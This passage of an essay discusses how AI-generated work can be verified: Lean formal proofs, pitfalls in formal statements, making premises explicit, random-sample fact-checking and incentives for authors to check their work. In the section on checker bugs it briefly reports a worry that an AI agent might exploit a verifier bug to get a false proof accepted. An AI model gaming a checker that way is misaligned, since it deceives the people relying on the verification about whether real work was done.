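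Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. According to Hales, people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second without ever stopping would need more than six months to finish. A day later, a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct after four checks:

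1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

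The first check was easier because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported the statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's code. The rest mostly took computer time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied on only three assumptions, all standard in Lean. One independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

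Checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people found many in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models had become very good at looking for them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do so unless asked. Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

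### Reading the statement

Nobody had to trust Alpöge, the AI or the quality of the writing, but somebody had to check that the formal statement meant the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can mean the wrong thing. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses its type for natural numbers, but that type includes zero, so the statement looks like Fermat's theorem but is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

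That slip would do little harm, since Lean would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If someone mistakenly required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a trivial proof. A reader who looked only for the words "checked in Lean" would then think the famous theorem had a new proof.

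The formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. In around 38 of the 290 cases that Xena counts, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved the main results, but a hurried reader could easily assume it did.

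Some formal statements are very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Anyone who wants to rely on a proof of the conjecture will have to read those lines or trust them.

### Why most arguments can't take this form

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it can't check that the premises are true of the world. The wellness report's argument depends on a simple identity:

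observed difference in cost = effect of the programme + difference there would have been anyway

Lean could instantly confirm that if the last term is zero, the programme saved $1,150 per head. Whether the term is zero depends on the employees. If those who joined already cost $1,384 less per head than the others, as in the University of Illinois trial, the programme would have raised costs by $234 per head.

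The lack of shared definitions is another obstacle. Mathlib contains more than 100,000 definitions that mathematicians can share, but employers and doctors have no comparable library that fixes what "poor health" means. Most everyday arguments also aim to show that a conclusion is likely rather than prove it, and people often disagree about how much a piece of evidence should count.

### Setting out the argument and the data

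Writers can still borrow one habit from formal proof, which is to state every premise and inference separately. The wellness report would then look like this:

1. Employees who joined cost the plan $1,150 less per head than those who didn't.
2. Without the programme, the two groups would have cost the same.
3. So the programme saved $1,150 for each of the 640 people who joined, or $736,000.
4. Employees at other sites would respond in the same way.
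5. So the company should extend the programme to all sites.

The second and fourth lines do not appear in the original. Once they are written out, a reader can ask for evidence for each. Dycke and Gurevych used a similar chain, and they argue that a reader can check most of its upper links from the paper alone. Readers need background knowledge mainly to judge the method.

It is unclear how many more errors readers would catch with arguments in this form. A careless writer or a language model could leave out the second line. When GPT-4o-mini extracted the chain from research papers, human annotators judged 77 per cent of the elements they examined to be accurate. People would therefore need to check an automatic outline against the text, at least if a model of that age produced it.

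Journals and clients can also require writers to share their data and code, so that anyone can rerun the analysis and check whether it gives the published figures. That is how Chandna and colleagues discovered that Wen's team had trained a model on stories with most of the text missing. Rerunning the wellness analysis would only reproduce the $736,000, because the error wasn't in the arithmetic. But if the company's data included medical bills from the year before the programme, a reader could test for self-selection. Shared data helps much less if someone has invented it.

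### Checking a random sample

A reader who can't check every claim can check some at random. If a share p of the claims in a long text are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one wrong claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of a text's claims are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). Checking 20 claims takes an hour at the professional annotators' rate of three minutes per claim. Raising the chance to 90 per cent would mean checking 45 claims, which would take two and a quarter hours.

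The formula assumes that the text is long compared with the sample. If a report has only 40 claims, two of them wrong, the chance that 20 random checks include at least one wrong claim is about 0.76. The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every wrong claim in the sample. If the reader recognises only half, the chance of catching at least one falls from 0.64 to 0.40.

A sample of claims with no errors is weaker evidence of a text's accuracy than it may seem. If 14 per cent of the claims in a long text were wrong, 20 random checks would still find no errors about one time in twenty. The claims also have to be chosen at random, because people tend to pick ones that are easy to look up, and those are probably the ones a writer with a search tool gets right.

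Checking a random sample of claims can show that a text is careless throughout, but it can easily miss a single fatal mistake. If a report has 40 claims and its conclusion depends on one bad inference, a random sample of 20 has an even chance of including that inference. Readers do better when they always check the main inference and sample the rest.

### Who should pay for the checking

A model can write a report very cheaply, but every reader needs time to check it. If 100 readers each spend an hour checking 20 of its 40 claims, they spend 100 hours in total. At the same rate, the author could check all 40 in two hours, which is a strong argument for requiring authors to check their own reports.

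Conferences have begun to insist that authors check their papers. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, calls accuracy a fundamental responsibility of authors. Its final checks in 2026 found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers, according to Badalova and Mayr, and it decided that affected papers must be resubmitted. ICLR considers authors who submit hallucinated references to be in breach of its code of ethics.

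Readers can't see whether an author has checked a text, so it helps to ask for evidence they can verify quickly. For example, an author could quote the passage that supports each citation and give the page number, which would spare readers most of the searching. Formal proof takes this idea furthest. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. The author produces the formal proof, and readers need only read the statement and run a checker, although checking a very large proof requires a powerful computer.

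Where no such evidence is possible, authors have to fear being caught. Checking pays for a purely self-interested author if

cost of checking < chance of an error × chance that someone exposes it × penalty

Suppose that looking up 50 references takes 50 minutes, that an unchecked paper has a 2 per cent chance of containing a fake one, and that someone would expose it one time in ten. Checking is then worth the author's time only if the penalty would set them back more than 25,000 minutes, or about ten weeks of full-time work. A rejection might set them back that much, and arXiv's one-year ban could easily set them back more.

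Bad reasoning is much harder to punish, because the author can usually call it a difference of opinion. If the chance of exposure were one in a thousand and everything else stayed the same, the penalty would have to equal about 20 years of work. No journal can impose that, so penalties are likely to improve reference lists without improving the arguments much.
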